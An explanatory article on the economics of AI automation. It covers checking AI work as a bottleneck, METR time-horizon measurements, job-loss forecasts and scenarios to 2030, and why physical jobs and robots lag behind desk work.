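# Will people become the bottleneck once AI automates intellectual and creative work?

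## What does it mean for human workers to be a bottleneck?

A bottleneck is a step or input whose limited supply holds back total output, such as a slow machine or a scarce part in a factory. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over desk work, economists and software engineers have begun to apply the word to people, because work that AI finishes quickly then waits for someone to check it or decide what comes next. Lee Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes this happening at Google's Office of the CTO, where people and AI systems share the work. The team began to produce software much faster, and the delay moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

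The word "bottleneck" covers three situations that affect workers very differently. People may be a scarce input, so that output cannot grow without more of their work and their work gains value. They may be a removable step, and the process would run faster, and perhaps better, without them. Or their work may stop limiting output, so that the economy grows whether or not they do more of it. Someone who predicts that humans will be the bottleneck may therefore mean that workers will be well paid or that they should be removed from the process.

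### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A lawyer who prepares contracts, for example, talks to the client, drafts the text, checks the draft and negotiates with the other side. Automation moves a task from people to machines, including software. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe firms as automating each task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person for that task.

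Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, so that more of one makes the other less valuable. They are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. The lawyer and an AI system are substitutes in drafting, because either can write the contract, and cheap AI drafts lower what anyone will pay a person to write one. Drafting and checking are complements. A draft is worth little until someone has made sure it is right, so more drafts increase the demand for checking. Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as substitutes within each task, and the tasks as complements to one another. This explains how a computer can raise workers' pay for tasks it doesn't help them do. For example, it can increase the demand for the lawyer's negotiating by producing more contracts that need to be negotiated, without making the lawyer a better negotiator.

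Whether the lawyer gains depends on the lawyer's other tasks and on how much legal work clients want. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay by Joshua Gans, starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may spend the time on the client's strategy, offer a better service at a lower price and win more business. But if clients want no more legal work than before, the firm will need fewer lawyers.

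### A ten-hour job

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a contract, eight drafting it and two checking it. The firm then gives the drafting to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) suggests thinking of an agent as a research assistant who works entirely by computer and video call. The firm's agent drafts 100 times faster than the lawyer, so the drafting takes 0.08 hours (just under five minutes) instead of eight.

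| | Drafting (hours) | Checking (hours) | Total (hours) | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer does everything | 8 | 2 | 10 | none |
| AI drafts, lawyer checks as before | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8 times |
| AI drafts, and its drafts need more checking | 0.08 | 3 | 3.08 | 3.2 times |
| AI drafts, nobody checks | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 125 times |

With the check in place, a hundredfold gain in drafting speed makes the job less than five times faster, because checking now takes up 96% of the time. Even faster drafting would hardly help. An agent 1,000 times faster than the lawyer would save about four more minutes, and one that drafted instantly would still leave two hours of work, a fivefold gain at most. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Changes in checking time now matter much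 more. A lawyer who didn't write the draft has to look for doubtful clauses that she would already know about if she had written it. If that takes one more hour, the overall speedup falls by a third.

*Counting the Bandages* (Solomon Lijo, 2026) offers a thought experiment about the 125-fold gain from not checking AI work. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which uses figures from three companies' filings and would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes but leaves two wrong figures, and someone else will have to find them and deal with the consequences.

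Lijo proposes judging such savings by how serious an error would have to be to cancel them out. In the contract example, dropping the check saves two hours per draft. If one draft in ten contains an error that the lawyer would have caught, the firm comes out ahead only if dealing with that error takes less than twenty hours. Fixing a misnumbered clause takes far less time than that, but an error that leads to a lawsuit takes far more.

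Measured gains from AI on real tasks are smaller than those in the invented examples. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, puts the average time for an expert to do a task at 404 minutes and the time to review a model's version at 109 minutes. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, produced its version about 90 times faster than the expert. The speedup fell to 1.12 times once the researchers counted the review and a complete redo by the expert whenever the grader did not rate the model's version better. It was 1.39 times if the expert kept asking the model for new versions instead of redoing the work at once. The older GPT-4o beat the expert on only one task in eight, and trying it first made the job take longer.

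The figure of 1.12 is probably too low. Other experts re-examined the GPT-5 versions that had lost and most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human one, which is little reason to redo the work from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect reviewers to get quicker with practice, and they left out the time normally spent reviewing the human version. Counting catastrophic mistakes, which they also left out, would lower the figure. The limit set by review time is harder to dispute. Lijo calculates from the same data that review time alone would hold the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, even if every version were good enough to keep. A more capable model would raise that limit only if its work were also easier to check, or if people came to trust it enough to check less.

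### A hundred million times the computing power

The same arithmetic helps explain a puzzle about whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices (a routine operation on tables of numbers) very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

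If a researcher in 1972 spent half of each day calculating and the other half choosing what to calculate and interpreting the results, free and instant calculation would have doubled that researcher's output. Further improvements in calculation would have added nothing, because no calculating time remained to save. The actual gains were larger because people also found new uses for cheap computing, but someone still had to think of each use and judge the results.

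Jones calls such steps weak links, meaning essential tasks that limit output however well the other tasks are done. The economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist, and who is managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, compares them to the parts of a car. Even if some parts could handle 300 miles an hour, the car can go only as fast as the other parts allow. Average income in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year after 1970, though anyone who had known then how cheap computing would become might have predicted a transformed economy.

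An input can also become abundant while its share of income falls. In the San Francisco talk, Jones showed that the share of American GDP paid to computers rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s, then fell from 3% to 2% over 25 years. People bought more computers, but prices dropped faster than quantities grew. Jones thinks AI may follow the same pattern, becoming universal and cheap while high returns go to the things that stay scarce. Computers left a great deal of scarce work for people to do, and the precedent is comforting for workers only if AI leaves some too.

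### When people are the scarce input

If clients will not sign a contract that no lawyer has checked, the lawyer's checking time is a scarce input. Checking used to take two of the ten hours a lawyer spent on a contract. Now it is all the lawyer does, so the lawyer can handle five contracts in ten hours instead of one. Provided that clients want the extra contracts, an hour of checking is worth more than it was. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show in a model of a worker with limited time that automating some tasks can raise labour income, because it raises the value of the bottleneck tasks that remain. Autor (2026) shows the link in his lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics*, as an arrow from "bottleneck" to "labor demand".

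Radiologists are the usual example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Jones (2026), in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says this is because they do more than read scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a driverless car takes over every task in the job and leaves none for the driver that could become more valuable.

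Higher pay doesn't necessarily come with more jobs. Gans, drawing on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, describes an accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping is taken over by software. The clerk still handles exceptions, solves problems and deals with clients. Fewer people are qualified to do that work, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may grow while pay declines. In both cases, though, employers have their own reason to keep someone in the job, because they would have less to sell without that person.

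### When people are a removable step

Suppose the lawyer's check finds nothing that a second AI system would miss. The two hours then only add delay, and the 125-fold gain comes without the extra errors. The case for taking people out of some decisions rests on this assumption. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it already carries out the neighbouring ones, which is some evidence that automation spreads from one step to the next. A person who holds up the work between two automated steps therefore seems vulnerable to being replaced.

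A scarce input and a removable step can both create a queue, like the one for code review at Google, and both can pay well. Jones imagines that society might require a human to check the decisions of an AI that runs a company, and remarks that this human would still earn good returns. The requirement would create the scarcity whether or not the checking improved anything. The test is what would happen to the finished work, errors included, if the person left. A lawyer is a scarce input if fewer sound contracts would be produced without one. Otherwise, there must be some other reason for keeping the lawyer, such as wanting someone who answers for the result.

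This is why people disagree so much about verification, which means checking that work is correct and fit for use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of verification as the bottleneck to growth, which assumes that human checks catch what machines cannot. But a check that is indispensable this year may be redundant a few years later. Gans notes that wages are hard to predict during that transition, because better AI makes the remaining human task more valuable while also bringing the employer closer to not needing a person for it.

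### When human work no longer limits output

People might also keep working but stop mattering for growth. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) examines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, given enough compute. Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems. Because AGI would use compute on every task it did, it might be better to leave some tasks to people and use the compute elsewhere.

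In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take on every task that growth depends on. People keep some of what he calls supplementary work, which doesn't have to increase for the economy to keep growing. His tentative examples include literature, hospitality and judicial work. People would still earn wages, on average higher ones than before AGI. But no employer would pay a person more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, so wages would stop growing as fast as the economy, and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, would fall towards zero.

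Lawyers in that economy could not justify their work by arguing that contracts would stop being written without them. The argument for human work would have to rest on what people want from each other. Jones points to chess, which is more popular than ever even though a phone can now beat Magnus Carlsen. If most income came from machines, people's living standards would depend less on their wages than on who owned the compute and how much of the proceeds everyone else received.

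## Why do some people expect most intellectual jobs to be automated within years?

In the best-known forecast, Dario Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, traces his later statements. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he made the milder remark about everyone doing the last 10% of a job, and in June he argued that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

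The forecast was still in the news in November 2026, but reports differed on its scope. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) put the figure at half of entry-level jobs within one to five years, though its headline omitted "entry-level". *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) referred only to growing numbers of entry-level workers. The five years end in May 2030 if counted from the Axios interview, or in late 2031 if counted from November 2026.

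In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that by June he said he expected AI to help these workers complete tasks, not replace their roles. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". His correction was about the recent past and leaves open what will happen by 2030.

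Only Suleyman's original claim, read literally, covers most intellectual work, and he has since rejected the interpretation that people will lose their jobs. Amodei's claim covers half of the junior positions. Concluding from either claim that most intellectual jobs will be automated requires further argument.

### The argument in six premises

1. AI's abilities keep rising at their recent pace.
2. AI that does well on tests can also do whole jobs.
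3. AI does the work more cheaply than people, even after someone has paid for checking.
4. Firms adopt it quickly.
5. New tasks for people do not appear fast enough to make up for the lost ones.
6. AI speeds up AI research, so that progress accelerates.

The argument can do without faster AI research, which would only bring the date forward. It needs all the rest.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the participants into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "patient" think this will take several decades, because AI is unreliable and organisations change slowly. The "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes, though some of them agree with the alarmed that AI will soon be very capable. In April 2026 Tawil placed Amodei,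 Altman and Suleyman among the alarmed, but Altman and Suleyman softened their statements within two months.

### How METR measures ability

The main evidence for a steady trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

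The first step is to time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research. The blog emptysqua.re, in a review of the method, describes extra pay for speed or success and a limit of eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one. It then gives models the same tasks without a time limit and fits a curve to their successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

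p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in five hours. It means that the model completes about half of the test tasks that take a person that long.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

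| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

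Time horizons are four to ten times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, and the ranking of models can change. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. An employer who wants to hand over work without reviewing it would need far more than 80% reliability. For Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, and extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of three or four minutes. This is a large extrapolation, but it suggests why a model that can do two days' work may still need a supervisor.

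*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. A working year is about 50 working weeks, or between five and six doublings, so on this trend models would succeed at half of year-long tasks by mid-2028. At the slower pace that METR first measured, one doubling every seven months, they would get there in early 2030. Both dates fall within Amodei's original window.

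People who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40, about a working week. METR had changed its tasks by the time it reported that figure. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already put growth at tenfold a year after METR's January update. It also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of spending on compute. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

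The newest horizons are also the least certain. METR (2026) said in January that its suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are often guesses, and for Opus 4.6 the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to more than 60 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but it has little bearing on the recent growth, because Fithian finds that above 30 minutes difficulty rises nearly steadily with human time.

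### A faster fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's own figures suggest that one part of AI development has sped up. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They measure its errors by its loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code that the company had kept out of their training.

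Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then by 14% a year.

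The steeper line covers less than a year and a single company. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once. If so, the faster progress would end once OpenAI had caught up, whereas a lasting acceleration would show in the models of 2027. Broader capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

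Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful at work. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model with a lower loss gives its developers a better starting point, but nobody has shown how many more office tasks a model can do after a given fall in loss.

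### From tests to whole jobs

A program can check the answers to most of METR's original tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because the reward depends on a clear measure of success, so progress on them may not carry over to work where success is hard to define. METR's November update included some of that work. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

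Tests based on paid work give mixed results. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as the human version 83% of the time, Tawil reports. That is a large improvement within a year. But in March 2026 the best system on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of multi-day freelance projects, completed only about 4% of them to a professional standard. Part of the difference may come from the length of the projects, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will get all ten right only 11% of the time, if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

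A job also contains many kinds of task, and AI does some better than others. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue in which people use Claude for every task. Lichtenberg presents this finding as Amodei's own company rebutting him. The finding shows that no occupation has been fully automated, but firms can cut staff without automating every task.

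How much money AI saves depends partly on how much of its work people have to check. Top American lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, while software can work at night and employers pay no payroll taxes on it. But Tawil notes that even if a model is right 99% of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work. Better reliability would reduce that cost, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for arguing that AI will spread slowly, found only modest gains in reliability over nearly two years of rapid progress in capability.

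### How quickly firms adopt AI

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that the transition will be slow. He treats AI as "normal technology", meaning that it will affect the economy the way electricity and other powerful technologies did. He expects it to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but to take time, because after a technology is discovered, companies have to turn it into useful products and the people who buy those products have to reorganise their work around them.

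Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Tawil notes that factories took more than forty years to make the most of it, because owners had to redesign the factory floor. Offices that want to use AI agents face obstacles that a better model won't remove. Their records may be scattered across incompatible systems, and there may be no rule for who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. In law and medicine, licensing also limits what software may do.

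People alarmed about automation reply that competition will force firms to adopt AI quickly. A new firm built around AI has no old workflow to redesign, and it can take business from firms that do. People can also use AI through software and computers they already own, whereas factories switching to electricity needed new motors and often a new layout. Even Narayanan observes that software engineering and AI research are changing very fast. The two sides disagree about whether law firms and hospitals will follow software companies within a few years, or whether software is unusual because its workers build their own tools and can test the results.

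AI use was still limited in late 2025. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) cite US Census Bureau surveys in which 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. Most of these firms used it for only a few tasks. The economists therefore assume that in mid-2026 people used AI about one in every ten times they did a task it could help with.

### Whether new work appears

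Technology has always destroyed tasks, but new ones have appeared, so mass unemployment has not followed. Tawil cites an estimate that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to follow this pattern and predicts record growth in jobs and wages. The economist David Autor thinks such an outcome is possible but not guaranteed, depending on whether employers and governments choose uses of AI that extend what workers can do.

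The historical record is less reassuring in its details than in its long-run total. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated tasks from 1987 to 2017. Some workers lost out even in periods of growth. Wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply when mechanised looms spread in the early nineteenth century.

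Amodei expects worse this time because AI is improving over years instead of decades, and in many occupations at once, which leaves displaced workers fewer places to go. A more basic worry is that new tasks may no longer create jobs. In the past, new tasks went to people because machines could not do them, but AI might learn them as quickly as a person can. The optimists' case therefore depends partly on AI remaining weak at something customers want more of.

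### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress could be even faster than the METR trend. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by shortening their forecasts. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

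This forecast covers one occupation, which is unusually well suited to AI because most of the work happens on computers and the laboratories have a strong incentive to adopt their own tools. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because companies would still have to bring the resulting systems into other workplaces. He thinks the comparison with past technologies holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

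Korinek and colleagues find that faster research in general would raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. Physical work such as experiments would still slow research, and new ideas take time to accumulate. But their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and they call the result a probable lower bound.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

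Korinek and Jones, with McCrory and two colleagues, also wrote a technical report that models what different answers to these questions would mean for American workers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents the results to the public. The model's inputs are how much work AI can do, how often people use it for that work, how much it automates outright, and how many new tasks it creates.

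| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for that work | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does outright | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
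| Unemployment | – | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | nearly 12% |
| Labour share | about 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the unemployment Amodei warned of, and only the lower end of his range. It assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people in knowledge work, and Anthropic thinks the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Nearly one in five knowledge workers would be unemployed. Compared with a world without AI, pay would be 11.5% lower in knowledge work and 34% higher in other occupations. Even so, AI would do only about half of today's knowledge work.

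To get there, the share of all work done with AI would have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. AI's ability to do a wider range of work would account for a factor of 3.6, and more frequent use for a factor of six. On these assumptions, a forecaster who is right about METR's trend but wrong about adoption would still miss most of the growth.

The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and McCrory stresses in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that people can influence which one comes about. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better suited to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already out of date. The model omits advances in robotics and the possibility that unemployed workers spend less, causing further job losses. In July 2026, McCrory expected no noticeable rise in unemployment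 from AI over the following year.

### What the surveys show

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed the answers into the model. The median answers produced roughly the substantial scenario, with GDP 10% higher by 2030 and unemployment around 5%. About one respondent in ten gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. Academic economists were more cautious in a 2026 survey that Tawil quotes. They expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 but did not expect "dramatically different economic outcomes".

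AI researchers' longer-term forecasts are very inconsistent. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group from the same sample gave a 50% chance by 2116 that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

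Both questions asked what would be feasible, not what firms would do, so slow adoption cannot explain the 69-year gap. If a job is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every job, so it makes no sense to forecast a later date for jobs. Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap, but the wording probably contributed to it. The group that forecast occupations first considered particular ones, such as surgeon, and tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work brings to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

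Both forecasts are also three years old and predate most of the progress METR has measured. A new survey might well give earlier dates. It would still need a separate question about when firms will have stopped employing people, since a machine that can do a job more cheaply does not replace anyone until an employer buys it and customers accept the result.

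## Why are physical jobs expected to be automated later, and how much later?

Forecasts of rapid automation mostly concern work done at a computer. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) puts the share of American workers with physical jobs at 30% to 44%, depending on the definition. Forecasters usually expect machines to take over these jobs later than desk jobs. Estimates of the delay range from a few years to most of a century, and much of the range comes from different assumptions about how quickly computing power and the number of robots will grow.

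### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People now call this Moravec's paradox. For a chess-playing robot, picking up a piece is harder than working out a move that beats a grandmaster.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had a very long time to improve how animals see and move, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that age alone can't explain the pattern, since communication is also an ancient skill and computers exchange information much faster than people do. He argues that a skill is hard for computers to reproduce if it is old and being better at it helped animals survive and breed. People misjudge the difficulty of such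 skills because nearly everyone has them to a similar degree. Climbing stairs seems easy because nobody is ten times as good at it as other people, whereas one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another.

Erdil therefore expected AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of research early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. He expected teaching and pharmacy to be automated sooner than that manual work because they demand little dexterity, even though they are usually done in person. Progress since 2024 has so far fit this order. AI agents have finished week-long software tasks, while robots still struggle to make beds.

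*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that treats AI as "normal technology", objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving out those two groups guarantees that the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other. The paradox has also been a poor guide to timing. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of a task that was hard for computers, until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. The essay warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so it may be a mistake to count on a long delay.

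This is a good reason not to derive dates from the paradox. The case for a delay is stronger when it rests on the specific obstacles robot makers face, because better software would remove only some of them.

### Where robots work in late 2026

Industrial robots are typically arms that repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. South Korea uses them most heavily, with about one for every nine manufacturing workers, compared with a world average of one for every 66.

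Developers of humanoid robots hope to automate work in places designed for people. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a few employers have used them for narrow jobs. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (storage boxes) at a Georgia warehouse belonging to the logistics company GXO, although that is not many for a large distribution centre. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots made by Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months. In each case the robots did one task in one controlled area.

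Plans for the next few years are also modest. GXO may put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. It expects purpose-built wheeled robots to do better in busy warehouses for now.

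It is unclear how many humanoid robots do useful work. The market research firm IDC estimates that makers shipped almost 25,000 in the first half of 2026, and that about 30% went into real-world work. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a lower count of 19,100, with more than 70% in industrial or commercial use. Different definitions may explain the conflict. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count in which theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. A robot that entertains shoppers is in commercial use, but it may not be doing work that people were previously paid to do.

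### Training data and reliability

Language models learned from text that people had already written. There is no comparable store of data on how hard fingers press or how a towel moves as someone folds it, so robot makers have to collect it. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test by Figure that suggests how much such data matters. The company's robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. With a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, they succeeded in 9%.

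These are the company's own results, but even taken at face value, they show a large gap between physical and desk work. The robots' success rate on chores such as making a bed, which takes a person a few minutes, is about the same as that of leading AI models on software tasks that take a person a week. However, the jump from 9% to 56% came from better training, which suggests that the robots' bodies were not the main limit on these chores.

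Physical jobs can also be hard to automate because they depend on touch, which written work doesn't. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric. The robot distorts the cloth if it uses too much force and can't grip the cloth if it uses too little.

Physical mistakes can also be expensive or dangerous. A person can delete a bad paragraph, but a robot that drops a heavy box may break the contents or injure someone. Agility told American regulators that its robot Digit had moved about 25,000 totes at the factories of the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy, which leaves around 500 totes that someone may have had to deal with. Errors would accumulate over longer jobs, as they do for AI agents. At 98% accuracy per step, a robot would finish only about a third of fifty-step jobs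 without a mistake.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most advanced case of a robot working among the public, and they show how long it can take to make one reliable enough. Google began testing them on public roads in 2009. Eleven years later, in 2020, Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the general public in Phoenix. Driving is a fairly simple physical task in some respects, because the computer mainly controls steering and speed, traffic follows written rules, and the car never has to pick anything up. But it has to cope with rare events at speed, and its mistakes can kill people.

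Proving that a driverless car is safe also takes time. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so a company would need about that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer. Less serious crashes are more common, so they give an earlier indication. The law may also delay technology that works. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes driverless cars as already much safer than human drivers, yet some people want to ban them now that they are on the road.

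Warehouse robots can avoid some of this delay because their owners can keep people out of the way. A robot that lifted patients or cooked in a family's kitchen would be more like the car, since it would have to be safe around people who hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

### The cost and supply of robots

The average humanoid shipped in early 2026 cost about $29,600, less than an American warehouse worker usually earns in a year. If it could do that worker's whole job, it would soon pay for itself. But making a humanoid useful costs more than buying one. Sellers reports that employers pay Agility about $500,000 to try its humanoid, Digit, in their own operations.

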